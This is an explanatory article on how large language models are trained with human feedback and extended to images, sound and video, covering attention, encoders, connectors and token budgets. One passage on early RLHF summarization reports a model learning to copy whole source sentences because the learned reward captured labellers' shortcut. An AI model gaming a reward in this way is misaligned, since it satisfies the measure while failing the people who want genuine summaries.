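# Multimodal input and reinforcement learning from human feedback in large language models

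## What language models are and how they are trained

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, that computes how probable each possible next piece of a given text is. A program can write sentences, and then pages, by repeatedly running the network, picking one of the probable pieces and adding it to the text. The first widely known large language models worked only with text, and they often produced something other than what the user had asked for.

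Developers have since extended the models to further modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text, images, sound or video). They have also trained the models on people's judgments of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Neither change replaced the models' underlying mechanism.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Before the network runs, a separate program splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is an ordered list of numbers set during training. Each vector has 12,288 numbers in GPT-3, the larger successor introduced in *Language Models are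 Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020).

If each word in the unfinished sentence "Anna dropped the glass and it" is one token, the model converts the sentence into six vectors. At this point, the vector for "it" is the same as in any other sentence and contains no information about the glass. The vectors also don't encode word order, so the model adds information about each token's position to its vector.

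Combining the tokens is the job of attention, the central operation of the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. From each token's vector the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update "it", the network multiplies the query of "it" with the key of every token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which yields one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, because very large scores would stall training. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for "it" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key, the whole operation is:

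Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the scaled scores for "it" are 3 for "glass", 1 each for "Anna" and "dropped", and 0 for the other three tokens. Softmax then gives "glass" a weight of about 0.70, "Anna" and "dropped" about 0.10 each, and the rest less than 0.04 each, so most of the information that reaches the position of "it" comes from "glass". Real attention patterns are rarely this clear-cut, but they are calculated the same way.

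A mask restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions, so "glass" can draw on "dropped" but not on "it". Without the mask, the network could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. Each layer runs many attention operations in parallel and then passes every position's vector through another small network. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention operations in each. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "it" into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. For example, "broke" might get 0.5, "shattered" 0.2 and "sang" almost 0. The program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the resulting seven tokens.

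The vectors in this procedure do not have to come from words, so they can also come from images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on models that combine vision and language, calls vectors computed from an image "visual tokens". In many designs, they take up positions in the input sequence just as text tokens do. Longer sequences require more computation. Attention compares positions with one another, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length, as Vaswani and colleagues explain. Sequence length is also limited, and GPT-3 could take in no more than 2,048 tokens at a time.

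### Three kinds of training

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token at every position in a vast body of text, and the training program compares each prediction with the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that token is "broke", the loss is 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts all the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that lowers the loss. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

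The text itself supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label the data, which makes training possible at an enormous scale. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the mix came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that the developers filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes, and the rest came from other web pages, books and English Wikipedia. The developers sampled more often from the sources they thought were better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Training a model to predict text also gives it a good deal of knowledge. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test with no examples in the prompt, and 71.2% with several solved examples.

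Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model answers. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. A person, or in later practice often another model, writes each answer. The loss is the same as before, and only the data are new. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts in this step for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 adapted to follow instructions.

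In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the loss used in imitation training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every example in the data, including the poor ones.

Reinforcement learning instead uses prompts without answers. The model, called the policy in this setting, writes an answer, which receives a score called the reward. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. A single score for a whole answer provides far less information than a correct token at every position, and it doesn't show the model what a better answer would have looked like. But the developer needs only a way to judge answers, and judging them is often much easier than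 writing them.

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known result. When quality depends on human judgment, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score the better answer in each pair higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is reinforcement learning that uses the reward model's scores as the reward.

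The table compares the stages, using the amounts that Ouyang and colleagues give for the 175-billion-parameter models. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Stage | Data | Signal | Amount of data | Computing (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (GPT-3) | Plain text | The actual next token, at every position | 300 billion tokens | 3,640 |
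| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | The next token of the example answer | About 13,000 prompts | 4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts alone | One score for each answer the model writes | About 31,000 prompts, after rankings on 33,000 for the reward model | 60 |

The two later stages together used less than 2% as much computing as pre-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) inferred that fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already had and can teach it little that is new. The inference is plausible for InstructGPT, but it depends on the amount of computing used, and developers can use more for reinforcement learning.

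### Why predicting text is not enough

A text-only language model cannot take in a photograph directly, because its input is a list of vocabulary entries. Writing out the brightness values of the pixels as text is impractical. Even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, more than seventy times the number of entries that fitted into GPT-3's input, and web text contains almost no pictures in this form for a model to learn from. Developers therefore convert images into vectors and train the model on images and text together.

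GPT-3 can take an instruction as input, but it is trained to predict what would probably come next if the prompt were on a web page, where a request can be followed by things other than an answer. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with the theory of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and got three more requests for stories. This is a sensible continuation, because such a request could easily appear in a list of writing exercises.

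These prompts were chosen to illustrate the point, but the outputs were not selected. When asked about a piece of code in another example, GPT-3 gives an actual answer about half the time. Including a few worked examples in the prompt also helps. So the model can often do the task, but it doesn't do so reliably when asked. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning address this problem.

Human feedback and multimodal input solve different problems. InstructGPT kept GPT-3's architecture, which accepts only text, so no amount of human feedback could have given it access to a picture. A model trained only on web pages with images can take a photograph and a question as input, but it may well continue them with a caption or a second question instead of an answer. In 2020, Brown and colleagues discussed the limits of pure text prediction and listed several promising directions, including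 learning the objective from humans, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding modalities such as images.

### From game clips to GPT-4

Preference learning of this kind predates its use in language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. They wanted to train systems for goals that people can recognise but can neither demonstrate nor write down as a formula. Contractors compared pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The contractors judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

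Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language two years later, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With 5,000 human comparisons, the model learned to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Summarization was less successful, because after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked these summaries, possibly because some of them looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. The reward had captured this shortcut along with the labellers' preferences, and the method has had the same problem ever since.

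GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It handled only text and was trained without human feedback. That September, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries, supervised their labellers much more closely, and trained a model whose summaries people preferred to those of much larger models trained by imitation alone. In January 2022, InstructGPT extended the procedure from one task to the range of requests OpenAI's customers were sending, and OpenAI made it the default model on its paid API.

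OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer that combines multimodal input with RLHF: it accepts images and text, responds in text, and was pre-trained to predict the next token before being fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI did not disclose how images enter the model. Citing competition and safety, it also withheld details of the model's architecture, its size, the composition of its training data and the training method. Anyone who wants to know how such a system works has to look at models whose developers published more.

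Newer models have since replaced all of these systems. In mid-November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model can run loosely specified engineering work for days. But Hong tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

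### The order of the work

To build an assistant that can answer questions about pictures, a developer generally starts by converting images into vectors that the language model can use, often with a separate network called a vision encoder. The developer then trains the model on data that combines images and text, so that it learns to connect those vectors with words, and uses supervised fine-tuning to get it into the habit of answering. Feedback training comes after fine-tuning because people can compare only the answers a model already produces, and they have little to choose between if all the answers are bad. Finally, the developer checks what the model now does, including behaviour that nobody rewarded or penalised. In practice the sequence loops. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can collect new comparisons on the improved model, train a new reward model on them, and run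 the reinforcement learning again.

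## Turning images, sound and video into model input

Most designs convert an image into vectors for the language model in three stages. A program first cuts the image into small squares called patches. A vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors that reflect what the patches show. Finally, a few layers called the connector convert those vectors into ones the language model can process. Any of these stages can lose detail that the language model can't recover.

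### One photograph, step by step

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, has one of the simplest designs for handling images. When a user uploads a photo, a program pads it to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 336 divided by 14 is 24, this gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. Each patch is a list of 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels.

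The encoder is a vision transformer, which works much like the transformer in a language model. As Vo explains, it turns each patch's list into a vector with a learned projection, then refines all the vectors through layers of attention. The attention has no mask, so each patch can use information from every other patch. At the start, the vector for one patch may reflect only a dark vertical stroke. After many layers, it can also reflect that the stroke is part of a letter on a sign above a door.

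LLaVA-1.5's encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, but the smaller version of its language model takes vectors of 4,096 numbers. The connector, a two-layer network, converts each vector separately into a visual token. The program looks up a vector for each text token in the prompt and inserts the visual tokens where the image belongs. With 40 text tokens, the model receives a sequence of 616 vectors, which it processes as it would text. When it computes the first word of the answer, attention can give large weights to the few visual tokens that cover the sign.

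The patches enter row by row, so a patch and the one directly below it are 24 positions apart. Encoders therefore add information about each patch's row and column, and some developers do the same inside the language model. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes position codes with separate parts for time, height and width. In an earlier version, each part had its own range of frequencies, which worked badly for long videos, so Qwen3-VL gives each part frequencies from across the whole range.

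Many newer models don't resize every image to a fixed size, so the number of tokens depends on the resolution. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained models in which each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore becomes 32 rows of 32 tokens, or 1,024 in total. Doubling both sides of the image would quadruple the number of tokens, and attention among them would take sixteen times the computation.

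Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, instead limits the number of visual tokens per image. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the limit can be 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, and each token covers 48 by 48 pixels. A program scales the image to fit the limit while roughly keeping its proportions. With a limit of 280, it shrinks the 1,024-pixel square to 768 pixels on each side, which gives 256 tokens. With a limit of 1,120, it enlarges the square to 1,584 pixels on each side, which gives 1,089 tokens but adds no detail.

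### Training the encoder on captions

An encoder must be trained before its vectors relate usefully to the content of an image. Many current encoders derive from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a single vector and another that does the same for a text. Training moves the vectors of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart.

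In each step, the program draws a batch of N image-text pairs, scales all the vectors to length one, and compares every image with every text. Let uᵢ be the vector of image i and vⱼ the vector of text j. The similarity is sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ / τ, where τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. The contrastive loss is:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

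The first term is the loss for picking the right text for image i out of the N texts in the batch, and the second is the loss for picking the right image for text i. Suppose the batch has three pairs, and a photo has a similarity of 5 with its own caption and 2 and 1 with the other two. Softmax gives the right caption a probability of 0.94, so the first term contributes a loss of 0.07. If the 5 and the 2 were swapped, the probability would be 0.05 and the loss 3.1.

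The sums run over the whole batch, so no part of the loss can be finished until every image has met every text. That is awkward when a batch has 32,768 pairs, as CLIP's did, and many chips share the work. SigLIP, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, replaces the multiple choice with a separate yes-or-no decision for each combination:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t uᵢ · vⱼ + b) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The label zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and t and b are learned. False pairs vastly outnumber true ones, so b starts at a strongly negative value to make the model initially predict that pairs are false. Because each pair is judged independently, the chips can process the batch in pieces, using less memory. Training also works better with small batches.

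Both losses train the encoder to represent whatever distinguishes one caption from another. An encoder can match a photo with "a receipt on a wooden table" without representing the total on the receipt. This is probably one reason developers keep training these encoders before or after attaching them to a language model. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the Kimi Team trained a SigLIP encoder further to help predict captions, text in images and the positions of objects, without any contrastive loss. The Qwen Team also trained the encoder for Qwen3-VL further. In a comparison with the same small language model, this raised the score on questions about real-world scenes from 58.7 to 66.1, and about infographics from 65.3 to 67.0.

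### Connecting the encoder to the language model

Before vision transformers became dominant, many systems used object detectors and passed on one vector per detected object. Vo notes that this could miss the overall scene. Between 2022 and 2024, developers tried several ways of connecting images to large language models. These differ mainly in how many vectors represent an image and where those vectors go.

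DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) left the language model's existing layers unchanged and inserted new cross-attention layers between them. It first condensed each image into 64 vectors. In the new layers, the text positions supply the queries and the image vectors supply the keys and values, so the image takes up no places in the text sequence. A gate that starts at zero multiplies the output of each new layer, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. However, the new layers add billions of parameters in the largest version.

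BLIP-2, from Salesforce in 2023, condensed the image further. It has 32 queries, which are vectors learned in training and then kept the same for every image. Each query gathers information from the encoder's output through cross-attention, and the 32 resulting vectors go into the text sequence. This short input reduces the language model's computation, but even a detailed image, such as a page of small print, gets only 32 vectors.

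LLaVA, also from 2023, omitted the condensing step. Its first version multiplied each encoder vector by a single learned matrix and put all the resulting vectors into the sequence. This connector is easy to train and merges no vectors, but it makes the input much longer.

Meta's Chameleon (2024) converts images into discrete tokens, like those it uses for text. Its image tokenizer replaces the vector for each block of 16 by 16 pixels with the nearest entry in a fixed list of 8,192. The language model can then predict image tokens as it does text tokens, so it can produce images as well as read them. But each image token carries only 13 bits, while the pixels in a block take up 6,144. Meta reported that the tokenizer was poor at reproducing images with a lot of text, which limited what the model could read.

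Fuyu, which the company Adept released in 2023, projected raw image patches straight into the language model without a vision encoder, so the language model's layers had to learn to interpret them.

| Design | Early example | Vectors per image | Main cost | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | Flamingo | 64, outside the text sequence | New layers throughout the language model | Fine detail, if the image is condensed first |
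| Learned queries | BLIP-2 | 32 | A query network that needs its own training | Small text, crowded scenes |
| Projection | LLaVA | One per patch, 576 in version 1.5 | Long sequences | Whatever the encoder left out |
| Discrete tokens | Chameleon | 1,024 at 512 by 512 pixels | A separate tokenizer and long sequences | Detail that no entry in the list can express |
| Raw patches | Fuyu | One per patch | More training for the language model | Little at the input, but a model with too little training makes poor use of it |

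Two of the designs used in these five older systems remain common. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-trained encoder with a light connector as the dominant approach. Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-VL and four of the five Gemma 4 models use it. The fifth, Gemma 4 12B, takes in raw patches, as does Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab.

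Developers have also refined the projection. Qwen3-VL's connector merges each square of four neighbouring vectors into one visual token, which cuts the sequence to a quarter of its length. To make up for lost detail, the model uses a mechanism called DeepStack. It takes vectors from three depths of the encoder, since the early layers keep edges and strokes that later layers turn into more abstract features. Separate connectors convert the three sets, which are then added to the vectors at the image's positions in the first three layers of the language model, so the sequence doesn't get longer. In a test in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, DeepStack raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0. The score rose by 2.3 points on questions about infographics and changed by no more than a tenth of a point on a test of reading text in photos.

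### Removing the encoder

Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that the company dropped the encoders because they add delay and take up memory, and this model has to run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The larger Gemma 4 models have a vision encoder with 550 million parameters. The 12B model replaces it with a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters, then adds information about each patch's row and column. A 48-by-48-pixel patch contains 6,912 numbers and the model's vectors have only 3,840, so even this multiplication has to discard some information. Inkling uses 40-by-40-pixel patches and a small four-layer network.

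Harwath and colleagues found that when a model has no separate encoder, the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work. They gave Gemma 4 12B the same speech recordings with different instructions and pictures, and compared the vectors at the sound's positions. Up to layer 12 of 48, the vectors hardly changed with the instructions and pictures, as if a separate audio encoder had produced them. Next, they processed text, image and sound separately through the early layers and merged them afterwards. On 1,142 questions that require both the picture and the sound, accuracy was the same as with joint processing from the start. So far, then, these models seem to make little use of the chance to combine the modalities early, which is one of the arguments for the design. Their early layers also did worse on some standard encoder tests than dedicated encoders a fraction of their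 size.

The most careful comparison of whether anything is lost when a language model learns to process images from scratch, without a separate encoder, was published in September 2026 by Chen and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They built language models in 11 sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters, and trained each size with and without an encoder. All were mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so each token used between 71 million and 2.4 billion parameters, depending on the model's size. One version had a SigLIP 2 encoder with about 400 million parameters, which continued to train along with the rest of the model. The other received raw patches through a light projection. Both versions used the same training data, half of it text and half images with text, and the same pixels and number of visual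 tokens.

A fixed amount of computing can go into a small model that trains on many tokens or a large one that trains on few. For each of six budgets, the researchers varied the model size and estimated the lowest loss the budget could buy. They then fitted a curve to these best results:

L(C) = E + K · C^(−γ)

C is the amount of computing in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. K and γ are fitted constants. The larger γ is, the faster the loss falls as computing grows.

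On plain text the two designs were almost identical, with γ at 0.097 without the encoder and 0.098 with it. On text paired with images, the encoder-free models did worse at every budget. At the largest budget, 10²¹ FLOPs, they needed about 1.6 times as much computing to reach the same loss. But their loss fell faster as computing increased (γ was 0.378 against 0.300), so the gap was closing. If both curves continue, they cross at 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². That is about 2% of the computing OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3, and less than a thousandth of the 10²⁵ FLOPs that Chen and colleagues estimate for Kimi K2.5.

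The crossover is an extrapolation to six times beyond the largest budget in the fit, and the experiment has no models beyond it. The researchers checked their method by fitting the curves to the four smaller budgets and predicting the loss at the largest. The predictions were off by 0.01% for the encoder-free models and 2.2% for the others, which is encouraging, but that test reached only 2.5 times beyond the fitted range. The interval accounts for noise in the fit but not for the possibility that the curves bend. The result also assumes that both designs share the same floor E, and moving the floor by 10% puts the crossover anywhere from 4.8 to 9.0 × 10²¹. Developers often train a model on more tokens than is optimal to make it cheaper to run. With five times the optimal number, the predicted crossover moves to 1.2 × 10²².

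The encoder also stayed the same size while the language models grew, so enlarging both might make the advantage last longer. But the main figures leave out the encoder's own computing, and counting it would make the crossover come earlier.

Results for different kinds of image vary widely around the average. In the fitted curves, the encoder-free models catch up first on science and mathematics problems, which have simple diagrams and depend mostly on language, then on charts, and considerably later on screenshots, reading text and captions. Consistent with this, the largest pair tested averaged 57.7 with the encoder and 51.2 without over 11 benchmarks, and the gap was wider on questions about documents, where the scores were 68.9 and 57.0.

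The loss itself is a rough measure of vision. A model can often guess the next word of a document from the previous ones, and its loss will fall as its guesses improve, whether or not it uses the image. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, published in November, separated the two. They scored the same text three times: with the real image, with the image's patches in random order, and with a plain grey image. The rise in loss from real to shuffled measures what they call layout information, which is what the model gets from the arrangement of the patches. Reading depends on it, because letters have to be in order. These are the losses on document images for a language model with 323 million parameters:

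| Image | No encoder | Frozen SigLIP 2 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Shuffled patches | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real | 1.52 | 0.92 |

The real document helped the encoder-based model much more than a grey rectangle did, but made little difference to the encoder-free models. Shuffling the patches removed the whole advantage. In answers about documents, the image also raised the encoder-based model's accuracy on digits from 62% to 90%, but raised that of the encoder-free models by only two or three percentage points. Neither doubling the document training data nor using finer patches fixed this. An untrained copy of the encoder didn't help within its 8-billion-token run, so the encoder's benefit at this stage came from its earlier training rather than its structure.

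These models were small, with at most about a billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens. When Ge and colleagues measured public models on the same documents, Gemma 4 12B and two other encoder-free families had 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information (a nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). Recent models with encoders had 0.65 to 0.82, and the older LLaVA-1.5 had only 0.19. So a model can learn to read without an encoder with enough training, although it's unclear which part of the training is responsible.

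The two studies are consistent. The encoder's advantage in layout information was 0.15 nats for science figures, 0.35 for charts, 0.50 for captions, 0.63 for documents and 0.67 for screenshots, and Chen and colleagues expect science figures and charts, which have the smallest gaps, to catch up first. But Ge and colleagues also found two training runs with almost the same overall loss that differed in how much layout information they used, so models with equal loss may not read equally well, even if the curves do cross near 6 × 10²¹. A pre-trained encoder still looks like the safer choice for a developer with a modest budget or one whose users mostly upload documents.

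### Sound

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second for speech. The usual design again has an encoder. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, a program first converts the sound into mel features, which record its energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing distinguishes them. An audio encoder with 305 million parameters then shortens the sequence and passes it through twelve layers that combine attention with convolution, an operation that compares neighbouring moments. The language model receives 25 vectors per second, each covering 40 milliseconds. Other developers use encoders such as Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech, or HuBERT and WavLM, which were trained on recordings without transcripts.

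Gemma 4 12B processes sound without an audio encoder. According to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), a program cuts the raw recording into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 measurements each, and one projection turns each piece into a token. A minute of sound therefore becomes 1,500 tokens. The model translates speech into English about as well as the 4.5B version, which has an audio encoder, scoring 26.4 against 25.5 from Japanese and 41.9 against 42.0 from German. But the 12B version's language model is much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that the encoder is useless.

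Transcribing the speech first would give the model far fewer tokens to process, only about 200 for a minute of talk. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice and background noise, and it passes any transcription errors on to the model.

### Video and the cost of a minute

A video is a series of still images, or frames, and even a short one has too many for a language model to process. Developers therefore keep only some of the frames, often one or two per second, and compress those.

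Kimi K2.5's encoder, MoonViT-3D, handles up to four consecutive frames as a group. It places their patches in one sequence, so attention can relate a patch to its neighbours and to the same spot a moment later. It then averages the four vectors at each spot. The group therefore uses as many visual tokens as one frame, and a video four times as long fits into the same input. The encoder uses the same parameters for single images, so what it has learned from photos carries over to video.

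The input also has to show when each frame occurred. Qwen3-VL puts the time in front of each group of frames as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", which uses a few more tokens. This replaced an earlier method that tied the position codes to clock time. In long videos, that method made the position numbers very large and far apart, and it needed training data at many frame rates.

For most of its video tests, the Qwen Team sampled two frames per second and allowed at most 640 tokens per frame. At these settings, a one-minute clip has 120 frames and up to 76,800 visual tokens, nearly a third of the model's limit of roughly 256,000. The table compares this with other ways of allocating tokens to the same clip.

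| Input for one minute | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | About 150 words | About 200 |
| Sound | 60 × 25 | 1,500 |
| One frame per second at Gemma 4's lowest limit | 60 × 70 | 4,200 |
| Two frames per second, 640 tokens each, averaged in fours | 30 × 640 | 19,200 |
| Two frames per second, 640 tokens each | 120 × 640 | 76,800 |

Longer videos have to be represented in less detail. The Qwen Team capped the total at 224,000 visual tokens, which is enough for about three minutes of video at full detail. They also allowed at most 2,048 frames, which a video reaches after 17 minutes. Each frame then gets only about 110 tokens, and in longer videos the frames must also be sampled further apart.

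### How lost detail shows in the answers

Lowering the token limit for an image degrades text first. On an A4 page at Gemma 4's limit of 1,120 tokens, ten-point type is about 22 pixels high and one token covers roughly eight characters. At 280 tokens, the type is 11 pixels high and one token covers about 30 characters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives scores for both limits. The first pair of columns shows the percentage score on questions about infographics, and the second pair shows the error in converting document pages to text, where lower is better.

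| Model | Vision encoder | Infographics, 1,120 tokens | Infographics, 280 tokens | Page error, 1,120 tokens | Page error, 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 550M | 92.0 | 82.8 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| 26B | 550M | 89.3 | 77.8 | 0.149 | 0.269 |
| 12B | None | 88.4 | 58.7 | 0.164 | 0.408 |
| 4.5B | 150M | 70.0 | 54.8 | 0.181 | 0.307 |
| 2.3B | 150M | 63.9 | 44.6 | 0.290 | 0.496 |

On a test of university-level questions with pictures, by contrast, none of the models lost more than 1.4 points. A developer who checked only that test would conclude that the lower limit has little effect. The encoder-free 12B model loses the most, and at 280 tokens it makes more errors on document pages than the much smaller 4.5B model. This is probably because the encoders first process patches of 16 by 16 pixels and only then average nine of them into one token. The 12B model must compress the whole 48-pixel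 block into one vector before any layer can detect letters in it.

Misread text is hard to notice because the answer usually still looks right. A language model is good at producing a plausible total for a receipt, and in experiments by Ge and colleagues, models correctly produced more than half of the digits in answers about documents without seeing the documents.

Counting fails for a similar reason. Suppose a photo 1,024 pixels wide shows a shelf of 50 jars, each 20 pixels across. At Gemma 4's limit of 280 tokens, one token covers about three jars, and at 70 tokens more than six. The model may still recognise a shelf of jars but give a number that is typical of such shelves. Miscounts can also come from strong but wrong expectations about what pictures contain. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training on counter-intuitive counting tasks because the model had learned such expectations.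 Asking again with an enlarged crop helps to tell the two causes apart. If the model then gives the right number, the first input had too little detail, and if the error persists at high resolution, wrong expectations are the more likely cause.

Sampling video frames can miss short events entirely. An event that lasts a fifth of a second has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame at two frames per second, and a 20% chance at one frame per second. Averaging frames can also dilute brief events. A flash in one of four frames makes up only a quarter of the average, although MoonViT-3D's attention across the group can capture the flash before the frames are averaged. Kimi K2.5 scored 70.4 on a test of fine motion, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 70.3, so the compression is at least compatible with good results.

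Tests of long videos can miss this problem. The Qwen Team inserted a single conspicuous frame into videos and asked about it. Qwen3-VL answered every question correctly for videos of up to 30 minutes, and 99.5% for videos of about two hours. This is strong evidence that the model can find one frame among thousands, but the test doesn't measure how often something important happens between frames. Comparisons between models have a related weakness. Because of technical limits, the team could give its own model up to 2,048 frames of a video, but only 512 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 256 to GPT-5 and 100 to Claude Opus 4.1. In an hour-long film, 100 frames are 36 seconds apart, so a model that misses an event may never have received a picture of it.

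## Training on text and images together

A language model trained only on text can't make use of visual tokens, however detailed they are. Developers train models to use them on one of two schedules. Some finish a text model first and add vision afterwards, which is cheaper because they can start from any good text model. Others mix images and text throughout a long joint run, so that the parameters adapt to both kinds of input while they are still changing quickly. In published experiments, mixing early has tended to work slightly better, but other things usually changed along with the timing.

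### Adding vision to a finished text model

A new connector starts with random parameters, so its first visual tokens are noise. If the language model trained on them immediately, the large early errors would change its parameters and could damage what it had learned from text. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which developers first train only the connector and freeze the encoder and language model, keeping their parameters unchanged. Developers then unfreeze the rest and train on instructions.

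LLaVA used an early form of this recipe. Its developers first trained the connector on about 600,000 captioned images, then trained the connector and the language model together on about 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. They kept the encoder frozen in both stages. This is very little data compared with pre-training, but it was enough because the encoder and the language model had each already been trained extensively.

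Qwen3-VL has the same opening step, but a far longer second part. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* divides pre-training into four phases:

| Phase | Parts that train | Tokens | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Connector only | 67 billion | 8,192 |
| Multimodal pre-training | Everything | About 1 trillion | 8,192 |
| Long context | Everything | About 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Very long context | Everything | 100 billion | 262,144 |

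Qwen3-VL's alignment phase, which accounts for only 3% of the tokens, uses captions, pictures of well-known things and images of text. The second phase adds web pages and books with their pictures in place, questions about images, science problems, tasks that require locating objects, and a little video. The third phase raises the share of plain text and adds much more video, and the last concentrates on long videos and documents. Qwen3-VL starts from a finished text model but then trains jointly on about two trillion tokens, so the two schedules differ less in practice than their descriptions suggest.

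Training the connector first can also help repair a model after its parts have been changed. To make *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026), NVIDIA shrank the language part of an existing model from 120 to 74 billion parameters and reattached the old vision encoder, whose vectors no longer suited the altered language model. NVIDIA retrained the connector alone on about 6.6 million image-text samples, then trained all the parts on a mix weighted towards vision. It reports that scores on visual tests recovered, with little or no loss on text.

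Much of the work in these stages goes into the captions. Captions from the web are often short or vague, so the Qwen Team had an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rewrite them in more detail. In a test for Microsoft's *Mage-VL* (2026), a small model for images and live video, the developers improved the instructions they gave their caption-writing model and trained on the new captions. Scores rose on all nine benchmarks, from 74.3 to 79.9 on infographics but only from 82.7 to 83.0 on diagrams. However, the new model is also trained to imitate any false details the caption-writing model adds. The Kimi Team strictly limited machine-written captions in its data for that reason.

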